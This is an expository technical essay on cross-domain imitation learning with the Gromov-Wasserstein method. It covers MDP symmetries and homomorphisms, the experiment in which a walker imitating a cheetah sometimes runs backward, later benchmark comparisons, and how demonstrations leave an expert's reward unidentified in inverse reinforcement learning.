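A symmetry of the domain maps its set of states and its set of actions onto themselves and preserves the dynamics and starting states. For GWIL, it must also preserve distances. The corridor's reflection is an example. Applying such a symmetry to a policy gives another policy that the body can carry out, by the same balance equation as in the proof, but this policy may lead somewhere else.

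A symmetry of the task is a symmetry of the domain that also preserves the reward, so it always turns an optimal policy into an optimal policy. The corridor's reflection is a symmetry of the task if cells 3 and −3 both hold goals with equal reward, but not if the only goal is at cell 3.

| Symmetry of | What it keeps | Example in the corridor | Effect on the return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the visited points | distances and weights | exchanging the outer pairs of an evenly spaced walk | none |
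| the domain | dynamics, starting states and distances | reflection, with a goal at one end | can lower it |
| the task | all of these and the reward | reflection, with equal goals at both ends | none |

Two policies can be isometric even when no symmetry of the domain connects them. Suppose a third action opens a side door in cell 1, but cell −1 has no such door. The reflection is no longer a symmetry of the domain, because that action has different effects in the two cells. But neither the expert's walk nor its mirror image uses the door, so the distance between them is still zero. An irregularity in the domain removes the mirrored solution only if it affects the behaviour being compared.

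### Maps that must keep the reward

Research on reinforcement learning already had a concept that builds the reward into the definition of a symmetry. Ravindran and Barto (2001), in *Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, define a homomorphism as a map from one Markov decision process onto another, usually smaller, one. A function *f* maps states to states and may merge several into one. For each state *s*, a function $g_s$ translates the actions available there. The map must satisfy two conditions:

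$$P'(f(s') \mid f(s), g_s(a)) = \sum_{s'' :\, f(s'') = f(s')} P(s'' \mid s, a)$$

$$R'(f(s), g_s(a)) = R(s,a)$$

The sum adds the probabilities of all the states that *f* merges with *s′*. The condition on *R* is the same as the reward condition in the GWIL theorem.

Their example is a square grid of 25 cells with a goal in the north-east corner. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through that corner swaps north with east and south with west, so going east from a cell is exactly as good as going north from its mirror image. Merging each cell with its mirror image leaves 15 cells, and an optimal policy for this smaller problem translates back into an optimal policy for the full grid.

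To prove this in general, Ravindran and Barto compare the value of a state-action pair with the value of its image, looking ahead one more step at a time. When we count only the immediate reward, the two values are equal because the map keeps the reward; if it didn't, the proof would fail here. Each further step adds equal rewards and leads to merged states with equal values, so the two values stay equal.

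These results concern finite sets of states and actions, but a simulated body has continuous ones. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) shows that a homomorphism still preserves values when states and actions are continuous.

A homomorphism that merges nothing is an isomorphism. The conditions of the GWIL theorem describe an isomorphism between the expert's task and the learner's, with added requirements on distances and starting states. So anyone who had φ and ψ could translate the expert's policy directly into an optimal one without any training. GWIL instead searches for any policy with the right pattern of distances, so it can run without the maps but can't guarantee an optimal result.

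An isomorphism between two tasks need not be a symmetry of either one. Ravindran and Barto point out that moving the goal in the grid from the north-east corner to the south-east gives an isomorphic problem. The map between the two problems flips the grid from top to bottom, exchanges north with south, and turns an optimal policy for one into an optimal policy for the other. If we apply the same flip but leave the goal in the north-east, the translated policy heads for the south-east corner, where there is no goal.

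Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, extend the idea to actions that take varying amounts of time. They warn that the conditions are so strict that a whole problem often has no useful homomorphism. Kim and colleagues relax the reward condition so that maps from the learner's task to the expert's need not keep the size of the reward, but a state-action pair may map to an optimal pair only if it is optimal itself. The corridor's reflection fails this weaker test too, because it maps the learner's leftward steps, which are not optimal, to the expert's optimal rightward steps.

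Another option is to fix in advance which features of a state can matter. Wolfe and Barto, in *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms*, start from a process with no reward and attach an output to each state-action pair, such as the position of an object. Their maps must preserve this output, so they are valid for every reward that depends only on it. In the corridor, using distance from cell 0 as the output allows the reflection, which is then safe for any reward that depends only on that distance. The reflection is ruled out if the output is the signed position. Choosing between these outputs requires some knowledge of the task, though less than the full reward.

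### How often a random copy is optimal

If training can end at any of several mirrored or rotated copies of an optimal policy, it would be useful to know what share of them are optimal. Fickinger and colleagues don't calculate that share, but a lower bound follows from the first two steps of their proof.

Let *G* be a finite group of symmetries of the learner's domain that also preserve distances. Because *G* is a group, undoing one of its symmetries or applying two in succession gives a symmetry in *G*. Let *H* be the subgroup of symmetries in *G* that also preserve the reward. Let π* be an optimal learner policy at distance zero from the expert, and write *g*π for the copy that a symmetry *g* produces.

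Every copy is a policy that the learner can carry out, because *g* keeps the dynamics and starting states. Every copy is also at distance zero from the expert, because *g* keeps distances and moves the weights along with the points. If *g* belongs to *H*, the copy has the same return as π* and is therefore optimal. So if we draw *g* from *G* with equal probabilities,

$$\Pr(g\pi^* \text{ is optimal}) \;\ge\; \frac{|H|}{|G|}$$

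where the bars denote the number of symmetries in each group.

For the corridor, *G* contains the identity and the reflection. With a goal at one end, only the identity leaves the reward unchanged, so the bound is 1/2. With equal goals at both ends, the reflection also leaves the reward unchanged, so the bound is 1.

In the grid, suppose that episodes start in the central cell and the goal is in the north-east corner. A square has eight symmetries, four rotations (including the identity, which moves nothing) and four reflections. Only the identity and the reflection in the diagonal through the goal leave the goal in place, so the bound is 2/8, or 1/4. This is also the exact probability, because the copies are spread evenly over the four corners and only one corner has the goal. A second, equal goal in the south-west corner would raise the probability to 1/2.

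The true probability can be higher than the bound. For example, suppose the corridor with equal goals at both ends has a third action, standing still, which lowers the reward by 0.1 in the left half and 0.2 in the right half. The reflection no longer preserves the reward, so the bound falls to 1/2. But an optimal policy never stands still, so both walks remain optimal and the true probability is 1.

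The ratio |*G*|/|*H*| is also the number of tasks consistent with the distances, because applying the symmetries in *G* to the reward produces exactly that many different reward functions. In the grid with one goal there are four, one for each corner where the goal could be, and the expert's pattern of distances fits all four equally well.

The bound doesn't predict how many training runs will succeed, because random seeds don't lead to each copy with equal probability, and one direction may be easier to learn than another. The group *G* also leaves out isometric policies that no symmetry of the domain produces. In the corridor with the side door and one goal, *G* contains only the identity, so the bound is 1. But the leftward walk still has a distance of zero, so training could still produce it, even though it earns no reward.

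Fickinger and colleagues observe that running the method with different seeds can find an optimal policy. If each run were an independent, equally weighted draw from *G*, five runs in the corridor with one goal would have a 31/32 chance of including at least one optimal policy, and five runs in the grid would have a chance of about 76 per cent. But all the copies have the same Gromov-Wasserstein distance from the expert, so someone who knows where the goal is has to pick out the optimal one.

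## What happened when a walker imitated a cheetah

In 2022, Fickinger and colleagues presented three experiments with GWIL in which the learner had a single recording of an expert and received no reward for the task. The two domains became less alike from one experiment to the next: first a maze and its mirror image, then two devices that swing up a pole, and finally the cheetah and the walker. Learners moved the wrong way only in the last experiment.

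### A maze and its reflection

The expert is a point that moves through a maze from a fixed start to a goal. Fickinger and colleagues reflected the maze to make the learner's domain, so the learner has to go down wherever the expert went up. The two mazes meet the conditions of the theorem, with φ reflecting the positions and ψ reflecting the actions. The learner found an optimal route without any information about the reflection.

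This success also depended on the maze's geometry, from which Fickinger and colleagues conclude that every policy isometric to an optimal one is itself optimal. They don't explain why, but the walls account for it. In an open room, the learner could trace a rotated or reflected copy of the expert's path from the start, and most copies would miss the goal. The maze's walls block those copies. A path of the right shape fits only if it follows the passages to the goal, and it then takes the same number of steps as the expert's. The experiment is good evidence that GWIL can find a reflection that nobody described to it, but it can't show how GWIL behaves when two directions are open, because the walls left only one.

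The end of the episode may also have revealed the goal to the learner. Each episode in the maze stops when the learner reaches the goal, and soft actor-critic normally counts no reward after an episode ends. Since every pseudo-reward is zero or negative, reaching the goal stops the penalties. The critic could therefore learn to value the goal whatever the demonstration contained. Runs with fixed-length episodes would show how much this mattered, but Fickinger and colleagues don't report any.

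A further set of runs added an explicit reward for reaching the end of the maze. Soft actor-critic learned nothing useful from that reward alone. When it also received GWIL's pseudo-reward, it did about as well as a comparison learner that had a demonstration from its own maze and minimised the ordinary Wasserstein distance. So a demonstration from the mirrored maze was about as useful as one from the learner's own maze, at least when the learner also had a reward for success.

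### From a pendulum to a cartpole

In the next experiment, the expert is a pendulum, a pole that turns about a fixed pivot. The learner is a cartpole, a pole hinged to a cart that slides along a track. The task is to swing the pole up from a hanging position and keep it upright. The pendulum's motor has only a sixth of the strength needed to lift the pole from rest at the horizontal, so the pole has to swing back and forth several times. The cartpole has no motor at the hinge, so it can move the pole only by pushing the cart.

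The pendulum's state has three dimensions and the cartpole's has five, so the theorem doesn't apply with Euclidean distances. Fickinger and colleagues nevertheless report that GWIL recovered the optimal behaviour without external reward. Their evidence is a sequence of frames showing the cartpole swinging up.

A left-right reflection does no harm in this task, because the pole ends upright whether it swings up clockwise or anticlockwise. Another isometry could do harm, although Fickinger and colleagues don't discuss it. A motionless pole stays at a single point in the state space, whether it is balanced upright or hanging down. The distances between its states are therefore zero in both cases and can't distinguish balancing from hanging.

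The learner can work out which of the two to aim for only from the swinging part of the recording, which may be short. Suppose the expert swings for a tenth of the recording and balances for the rest. In 81 per cent of all pairs of moments, both moments come from the balancing phase, and a learner whose pole just hangs there matches every one of those pairs exactly. It is penalised only on the remaining 19 per cent. Because this penalty is low, a learner could get stuck with the pole hanging, even though the imitation is imperfect.

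### Two directions from one recording

In the final experiment, Fickinger and colleagues trained a cheetah on the run task and gave the walker one recording of the trained cheetah. The walker moved forward or backward depending on the seed, and they note that it behaved like a cheetah in both cases. They had expected one of these two outcomes because they take the isometry class of the optimal policy to contain both forward movement, which is optimal, and backward movement, which is not.

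Frames and videos of the trained walkers show that both directions occurred, but not how often. Fickinger and colleagues plot the pseudo-reward for five seeds in each of the three experiments, and report that it converged quickly and consistently. These curves can't show which way a walker ran, since a backward run with the right internal distances earns the same pseudo-reward as a forward one. If both directions occurred among the walker's five seeds, similar final scores would be evidence that the two gaits do earn the same pseudo-reward, but Fickinger and colleagues don't report whether those seeds included both.

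Fickinger and colleagues also don't prove that the forward and backward runs are isometric. One could check by computing the Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the two walkers' recordings, or by comparing each walker's distance from the cheetah, but the paper reports none of these distances. Both walkers are very probably at a nonzero distance from the cheetah, because a distance of zero would require every pairwise distance to agree between two bodies with different joints, masses and sensors. "Isometry class" is therefore at best an approximate description of this result, and the two gaits may only be about equally good matches for the cheetah's.

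Fickinger and colleagues timed how long the imitating walker took to reach a horizontal velocity of 1, a modest speed that they call a walking speed. It reached that speed sooner than a walker trained with soft actor-critic on the run task itself. They acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the other walker was learning to stand as well as to run.

### What backward running earns

*DeepMind Control Suite* gives the cheetah's capped reward for forward velocity *v*, in metres per second, as a formula:

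$$r(v) = \max(0, \min(v/10,\, 1))$$

A cheetah that runs forward at 8 metres per second earns a reward of 0.8 per step, or 800 over an episode of 1,000 steps. The reward never goes below zero, so a cheetah that runs backward at the same speed earns nothing, the same as one that lies still.

The walker has a different reward, which combines an upright torso with forward velocity in its run task, according to *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). A walker that runs backward gets no reward for its speed and at most some for its posture. Even the forward imitator may fall short of the optimum if moving like a cheetah makes it lean. Fickinger and colleagues call its behaviour optimal, but they don't report its return on the walker's own task.

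Running backward is a failure only under these rewards. It counts as a solution for the suite's humanoid, as does running sideways. *The Laplacian Keyboard* includes run tasks for the walker with target speeds in either direction, so the backward imitator would be moving in the right direction in one of them.

The reward depends on the sign of the velocity, and the learner observes this velocity. The simulator tracks 18 numbers for the cheetah's state and passes on all but the horizontal position. But GWIL uses only the differences in each number between moments, and in a steady run the forward velocity hardly changes. Suppose it is 8.0, 8.2 and 7.9 at three moments. The differences would be the same if the velocities were 0, 0.2 and −0.1, which is running on the spot, or −8.0, −7.8 and −8.1, which is running backward. GWIL can therefore learn almost nothing about speed or direction from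 this number in the steady part of the run.

Other parts of the recording supply some of the missing information. If the cheetah starts from rest, the recording includes its acceleration, which shows how much its velocity changed but not in which direction. The leg movements also make running on the spot a hard solution to reach, because a body usually can't cycle its legs like a runner's without going anywhere, but they don't clearly rule out running backward.

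### Two ways the walker could match a run in reverse

The mirrored walk was possible in the corridor because the corridor works the same in both directions. The cheetah and the walker lack this symmetry, since the cheetah's front and back legs differ, and the walker's feet point forward and its knees bend only one way. The walker's left and right legs are exactly symmetric, but swapping them doesn't change the direction of travel. Something other than an exact mirror image therefore has to explain the backward run. Fickinger and colleagues don't investigate this, and the two explanations that follow are inferences from the bodies and the formula, unsupported by experiments.

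The backward gait may be an approximate mirror image of the walker's forward run. The cheetah's lopsided shape doesn't rule this out, because only the walker has to run backward, and its gait only needs roughly the right internal distances. A perfect reflection would need knees that bend the other way, but the walker might lean the other way and swing its thighs in the mirrored pattern while its knees and ankles do whatever keeps it upright. If the hips, torso and forward velocity contribute most of the distances, this gait could match the cheetah's nearly as well as the forward one does.

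The other possibility is a gait with its velocities reversed, like a film of the forward run played backward. The walker passes through the same poses, with its knees bending the normal way, but each part moves in the opposite direction. If *q* stands for the positions of the parts, *v* for their velocities and *a* for the action, the change is

$$(q, v, a) \mapsto (q, -v, a)$$

This preserves every Euclidean distance, as in the triangle of three moments, where the velocities changed sign and the heights stayed the same. The poses now come in the opposite order, but GWIL's distance doesn't depend on their order.

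A body could perform the reversed run in an idealised world without friction, because the laws of mechanics would work equally well in both directions of time and the same torques at the same poses would produce the backward motion. Real gaits, and realistic simulated ones, lose energy in the joints and when the feet land. A reversed run would have to add energy where the forward run lost it, which requires different torques, so the actions would no longer match exactly. The time-reversed walk in the corridor also had to use different actions, and its distance from the expert was small but not zero.

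The reversed gait seems the more likely explanation because it doesn't require poses that the walker's knees can't reach. But the evidence is limited, and the actual gait might mix the two. Playing the existing video of the backward run in reverse could help settle the question. If the walker reversed its velocities, the reversed video should look close to the forward run. If the gait was an approximate mirror image, the knees and feet should look mismatched with the direction of travel.

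Both explanations assume that the two directions score about equally. But the backward gait may score clearly worse, and training may have got stuck there on some seeds, since neither the solver nor the reinforcement learning guarantees the best result. Better training would fix the problem in that case, but not if the two directions were tied.

### Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques find the same method erratic

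Franzmeyer, Torr and Henriques also ran GWIL on similar bodies in *Learn what matters* (2022). They had a hopper (a body with a single leg), a walker and a halfcheetah each learn from each of the others. They measured how far the learner moved in the target direction, so a backward run counts as negative. They tried several settings for GWIL and found its results "highly stochastic", which they attribute to the properties of the Gromov-Wasserstein distance. In support, they cite Fickinger and colleagues' concession that GWIL recovers an optimal policy only up to isometries.

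That diagnosis is reasonable, but Franzmeyer and colleagues didn't test it separately. If isometry were the only cause, the individual runs should fall into groups, with some learners going forward and others going backward at a similar speed. Unstable training would spread the runs more evenly, with many learners hardly moving. They plot an average with an error band, which would look much the same in either case.

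Their own method also needs no demonstrations in the learner's body, and it uses only the expert's states, not its actions. It first identifies which parts of the expert's state matter by mixing real pairs of consecutive states with pairs drawn at random from the same recordings, then measuring how well each number in the state distinguishes the two kinds. For all three bodies, the torso's horizontal position ranked first, its height second, and the velocities of the smaller parts last. Franzmeyer and colleagues then kept only the numbers that describe the torso's position.

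Next, the method trains three things together:

- a map that translates the learner's state into these torso numbers
- a classifier that tries to tell the learner's translated steps from the expert's
- a policy that earns reward for steps that fool the classifier

The map is affine, meaning each translated number is a weighted sum of the learner's numbers plus a constant. Franzmeyer and colleagues also fixed the length of every episode, so that the learner couldn't earn reward simply by making episodes last longer. The maze may have created the opposite incentive, but both incentives come from letting the learner's behaviour decide when an episode ends.

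The hopper and the walker covered about 50 per cent of the distance they cover when trained on their true rewards. The halfcheetah covered about 13 per cent of the expert distance. The method beat GWIL in every pairing. It also beat GWIL by a large margin when it had only one expert recording, which is the fairest comparison because GWIL can use only one.

The learners' gaits were often nothing like the expert's. When Franzmeyer and colleagues translated the expert's state into three numbers, the hopper and the halfcheetah lay down on the floor and pushed themselves along. When they kept more of the state, the learners lifted their bodies and moved more like the expert, but performed worse on average and varied more between runs. GWIL compares the whole state and the action, which is consistent with its walker moving like a cheetah.

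However, this method's objective does not fix the sign of the map. Suppose the expert's torso moves from position 2.0 to 2.1. A learner can produce the same translated step either by making the same move with a weight of +1 on its horizontal position, or by moving backward from −2.0 to −2.1 with a weight of −1. The classifier receives the same input in both cases, so the reward is the same.

Franzmeyer and colleagues include a safeguard against maps that make any behaviour resemble the expert's. The map translates each state without regard to time, while the classifier receives pairs of consecutive states. The safeguard would detect a learner that visited the right positions in the wrong order, which GWIL's distance would miss. It does not exclude a map with a negative weight, because such a map translates states the same way at every time step and keeps them in order.

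Yet Franzmeyer and colleagues' learners reliably moved forward, so something outside the objective presumably favours the correct direction. The map's starting weights might happen to translate forward as forward, or the learner's body might make forward movement easier to learn. Franzmeyer and colleagues don't examine this, but they call cross-domain imitation an "under-defined problem" and accept that the risk of learning an incorrect policy remains. In their example, a humanoid imitating a cheetah could either crawl, to copy the gait, or walk, to go in the same direction.

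### GWIL as a baseline in later work

Two later papers compared GWIL with methods that learn from images. In *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning with Visual Observation*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2023) trained networks to separate what a body is doing from what it looks like. Their method beat GWIL in almost all their tests, even though GWIL had the expert's exact states and actions.

Choi and colleagues knew that this clashed with the original results and offered several explanations. Fickinger and colleagues had published a learning curve on which GWIL scores about 600 points on the cartpole, but in those runs the learner also received a sparse reward for the task. When Choi and colleagues trained GWIL on the pseudo-reward alone, it never scored highly, despite their efforts to tune it. They also pointed to the isometry limit and said that a demonstration covers only a fraction of what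 an optimal policy does. They argued that the Euclidean distance restricts GWIL to domains that differ by a rigid transformation.

The point about the added reward is the most solid of these, since anyone can check it against the original paper. The last point is too strong if the 2022 walker results are sound, because no rigid transformation turns a cheetah into a walker. The isometry limit also needs some care, because a reflected swing-up would still earn a full score on the cartpole, so a reflection can't be what lowered the score. A more likely explanation is that the pole hung still, which matches the long balancing phase.

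*Domain-Invariant Per-Frame Feature Extraction for Cross-Domain Imitation Learning with Visual Observations* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for 14 pairs of bodies, each averaged over five seeds and given with a standard deviation. The table shows some of these scores. For the running bodies, the reward depends only on forward speed and can be negative.

| Expert and learner | GWIL | Method of Choi and colleagues | Method of Kim, Lee and colleagues |
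| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pendulum to cartpole | 0.00 ± 0.21 | 528.54 ± 106.55 | 739.51 ± 48.54 |
| cheetah to walker | −0.06 ± 0.06 | 0.12 ± 0.07 | 2.84 ± 0.38 |
| walker to cheetah | −0.51 ± 0.13 | 2.78 ± 0.61 | 4.54 ± 0.86 |
| cheetah to hopper | −0.02 ± 0.04 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 1.14 ± 0.19 |
| hopper to cheetah | 0.33 ± 0.35 | 0.22 ± 0.22 | 2.32 ± 0.58 |

The comparison is uneven because the image methods also had recordings of random behaviour in both bodies, including the learner's own, and many more expert samples than GWIL's single trajectory. Kim, Lee and colleagues attribute their lead to better-designed rewards and don't explain GWIL's scores separately.

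The walkers' average score was −0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.06, which, taken at face value, means that all five hardly moved. If forward and backward runs had cancelled out, the standard deviation would have been much larger. For example, if three walkers ran forward at a score of 1 and two ran backward at −1, the average would be only 0.2, but the standard deviation would be about 1. This test reproduced neither the forward run nor the backward run of 2022.

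When the cheetah imitated the walker instead, GWIL scored −0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.13. With five seeds and so small a spread, no seed can have scored much above −0.25, so every cheetah went slowly backward. If the two directions were equally likely on each seed, the chance of all five going backward would be 1 in 32. Something about the cheetah's body or the training seems to have favoured backward movement.

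The low speeds could come from a fault in how these later teams set up GWIL, or from the unreliable solver. The distances themselves may also be partly responsible, because they carry little information about the speed of a steady run. A learner that shuffles its legs in roughly the right pattern can therefore collect much of the pseudo-reward without moving forward.

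## Four things a demonstration can leave open

The cheetah's demonstration left open which direction of the walker's motion corresponded to the cheetah's. Researchers who infer goals from behaviour have found three other things a demonstration can leave open: which reward the expert was earning, whether the expert was trying to maximise it, and which feature the reward depended on when several always occurred together. Any of the four can give a learner the wrong goal, but they cause harm in different circumstances, and resolving each one takes different information.

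### When an ambiguity does harm

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, argue that an ambiguity matters only relative to what the learner will use the reward for. They treat a source of data as a function *f*, which takes a reward function and returns everything that this kind of data could ever reveal about it. If the true reward is *R*, the learner observes *f*(*R*) and may settle on any reward that would have produced the same observations. They treat the intended use as a second function, *g*, which might take a reward and return its optimal policies. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

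$$f(R_1) = f(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1) = g(R_2)$$

In words, any two rewards that produce the same data must also give the same result in use.

In the corridor of seven cells, the expert starts in cell 0 and the only reward is 1 for reaching cell 3. The expert would behave the same way if the reward were 2, so a learner can't tell which it is from any number of recordings. The difference doesn't matter if the learner only has to reach the goal, but it does if there is a penalty of 1.5 for entering the corridor, because entering is then worthwhile only if the reward is 2.

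More data of the same kind never removes the ambiguity, because *f*(*R*) already contains everything that kind of data could reveal, but data of a different kind may remove it. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either does alone if each resolves something the other doesn't.

### The expert's reward

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell described all the reward functions under which an observed policy is optimal, and noted that there are usually a great many. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) give a small example in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves from place A to place B, perhaps because it likes B or because it dislikes A. If A and B are the only places, a learner that adopts either explanation will also move to B. If we add a third place, C, an agent that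 likes B still goes to B, but one that only wants to get away from A may just as well go to C.

The least informative explanation of a demonstration is a reward that is the same for every state-action pair. If all episodes last equally long, every policy is optimal under this reward, including the expert's, so a learner that maximises it may do anything, even in the expert's own domain. Ng and Russell suggested choosing, from all the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy stand out as much as possible from the alternatives.

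Skalse and colleagues exclude the constant reward by also assuming that the expert takes each optimal action some of the time. Under a constant reward, such an expert would sometimes walk left, so an expert that always walks right can't have a constant reward. Given that assumption and the complete policy, all the remaining rewards have the same optimal policies, so a learner in the same domain can safely use any of them.

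These remaining rewards can still look very different from each other. Ng, Harada and Russell described an important family of them in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999). Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and set it to zero wherever an episode ends. This function is called a potential. Potential shaping adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for each step:

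$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The reward here may depend on the next state, *s′*, as well as on the state and action. Over a whole episode, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential after the first appears in the sum twice, with opposite signs, and cancels. Only the starting state's potential remains, and it doesn't depend on the policy. Shaping therefore shifts every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

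The effect on individual steps can be large. Suppose that in the corridor γ = 0.9 and each cell's potential equals its cell number, except at the two ends, where the potential is zero.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 | −1 |
| **Return from walking right** | **0.81** | **0.81** |
| 0 to −1 | 0 | −0.9 |
| −1 to −2 | 0 | −0.8 |
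| −2 to −3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Return from walking left** | **0** | **0** |

A learner that maximises the shaped reward walks right, just as the expert does. Yet someone who read the shaped rewards as a list of likes and dislikes would conclude that the expert hates the goal and wants to be at the opposite end.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the domain, any change to a reward other than shaping and multiplying it by a positive number can make a suboptimal policy look best. Shaping is safe in every domain if the learner keeps the formula in terms of *s′*. If the learner stores only an average reward for each state and action, that average includes the old domain's typical change in potential, and the terms may no longer cancel in a new domain.

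Other differences between rewards can also stay hidden until the physics changes. Suppose a jump lands on a near ledge or a far ledge with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for either landing, and another gives 10 for the near ledge and −8 for the far one. Both average 1, so an expert has the same reason to jump under either. In a new domain where every jump reaches the far ledge, jumping earns 1 under one reward and −8 under the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that this can go as far as we like. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, some reward that fits the data has any average values we care to choose. (The result depends on letting rewards vary with the next state.)

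### What an imperfect expert reveals

A perfect expert shows only which action is best, but an expert that sometimes takes worse actions can also show how much worse they are. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an expert that receives a small bonus for keeping its choices varied, with a known weight λ. Its best policy follows the softmax rule, taking each action with a probability proportional to exp(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is the value of taking that action and then continuing as well as possible. If λ = 1 and the expert goes right 73 per cent of the time and left 27 per cent, then *Q* is about 1 higher for going right than for going left.

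Even an unlimited record of these choices doesn't identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function *v* that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function produces that policy and has *v* as its values:

$$R(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

The terms in *v* are a shaping term with the potential −*v*, so the demonstrations determine the first part of the formula but not the shaping term. With five states and two actions, a reward function has ten entries. The two action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy provides only one independent number per state, which leaves five numbers free.

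Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof that shaping can't affect this expert's behaviour. Shaping changes the values of all the actions in a state by the same amount, and the softmax rule depends only on the differences between those values. The converse is that two rewards with the same softmax policy can differ only by shaping. Kang credits this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it in 2002 for models of how people make a series of choices.

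Recordings from a changed situation can supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues show that if two experts have the same reward but different discount factors, or live in domains with sufficiently different dynamics, their policies together identify the reward up to a constant. Suppose one expert has γ = 0, so it cares only about immediate reward. Its choices show how the actions compare in immediate reward, while a far-sighted expert's choices show how they compare in immediate reward and future value combined. Subtracting the first comparison from the second shows how the actions compare in future value. If the actions lead to sufficiently varied places, this determines *v* up to a constant, and the formula then gives the reward. The constant doesn't matter unless the agent's behaviour determines when an episode ends, as it did in the maze.

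Later work has extended these results in several directions:

- Kang describes a remedy from economics that needs no second expert. If we already know the reward for one action in every state, all the others follow. In a classic model of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, which has a known cost.
- Kang also examines adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a relative of Ho and Ermon's classifier method that tries to learn reward and potential separately. The separation is reliable only if the reward depends on the state alone, the dynamics involve no chance, the recordings cover a well-connected set of states, and training reaches its exact optimum.
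- Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the identification results from finite sets of states and actions to general ones, which include the continuous states of a simulated body.
- Shehab and colleagues let the reward change over time, which leaves even more open. They select the reward that changes least often and give an efficient algorithm that finds it exactly.

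Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that identifying the reward is sometimes unnecessary. They substitute the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities for the true reward. The two differ only by shaping, so the difference between the returns of any two policies in the same domain is the same under both. A learner can therefore determine which of two gaits has the higher return under the expert's reward, and by how much, without resolving this ambiguity.

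Adding demonstrators doesn't always help. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) combines several imperfect demonstrators, each known to fall short of the best return by no more than a stated amount. Each new demonstrator either shrinks the set of rewards that fit or leaves it unchanged. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time in state-action pairs that nobody had visited before and its stated shortfall is small enough. But the constant reward always stays in the set, because every demonstrator is optimal under it, so another rule is needed to exclude it.

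### How the expert chooses

All of these methods assume that we know how the expert turns a reward into behaviour, at least roughly. People often fall short of their own goals in systematic ways, by putting things off or forgetting them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, therefore ask what we can infer about an agent's reward without knowing how rational the agent is. They call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner, *p*, so the agent's policy is *p*(*R*). Every planner has a negative, which flips the sign of the reward and then does what *p* would do:

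$$(-p)(R) = p(-R)$$

If we flip the signs of both the planner *p* and the reward *R*, the two changes cancel, so (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*). In the corridor, a perfect maximiser with a reward of 1 at cell 3 walks right. A perfect minimiser with a reward of −1 at cell 3 also walks right, because reaching that cell gives it the lowest return.

Many other combinations of planner and reward produce the same walk. A greedy planner, which maximizes only the next reward, produces it if each step to the right earns a reward of 1. A planner that always walks right regardless of reward produces it under every reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule any of them out.

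Choosing the simplest explanation may not identify the right reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out both the planner and the reward. By that measure, the maximiser with *R* and the minimiser with −*R* are almost equally simple, because adding two minus signs to a program for one gives a program for the other. The planner that ignores its reward may be simpler still, since every explanation has to reproduce the policy and this one contains little else. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases would need a longer program.

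This argument isn't fully rigorous, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the correct explanation takes a single symbol. They argue that their conclusion holds in any "reasonable" language, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". The sign flip doesn't depend on this argument, because the two combinations produce the same behavior whichever is simpler.

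The maximiser of *R* and the minimiser of −*R* act alike in every domain, so the sign flip doesn't affect predictions of the expert's behaviour, and recordings from new domains can't be used to distinguish the two. A second domain is so informative in Cao and colleagues' method only because the method assumes the softmax rule.

The harm comes when a learner infers a reward and then acts to maximise it. A learner in the corridor that maximises −*R* will avoid cell 3, so it earns 0 instead of 0.81 under the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy an agent follows without knowing the reward, there is some reward under which the policy falls short of the optimum by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

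Avoiding this requires an assumption that can't come from observing behaviour, such as that the expert is trying to succeed. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share some, because they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. The assumption is easy to justify for the cheetah because Fickinger and colleagues trained it to maximise its reward. We therefore know what kind of planner it has and can rule out the sign flip.

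### Features that occur together

Suppose the goal in the corridor is a coin, and the coin was in cell 3 in every recording of the expert. A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the right-hand end then give the same number at every recorded step. A learner that observed the rewards still couldn't tell these two apart, although it could distinguish shaped rewards, which differ step by step. The two rewards differ only on state-action pairs that don't occur until someone moves the coin.

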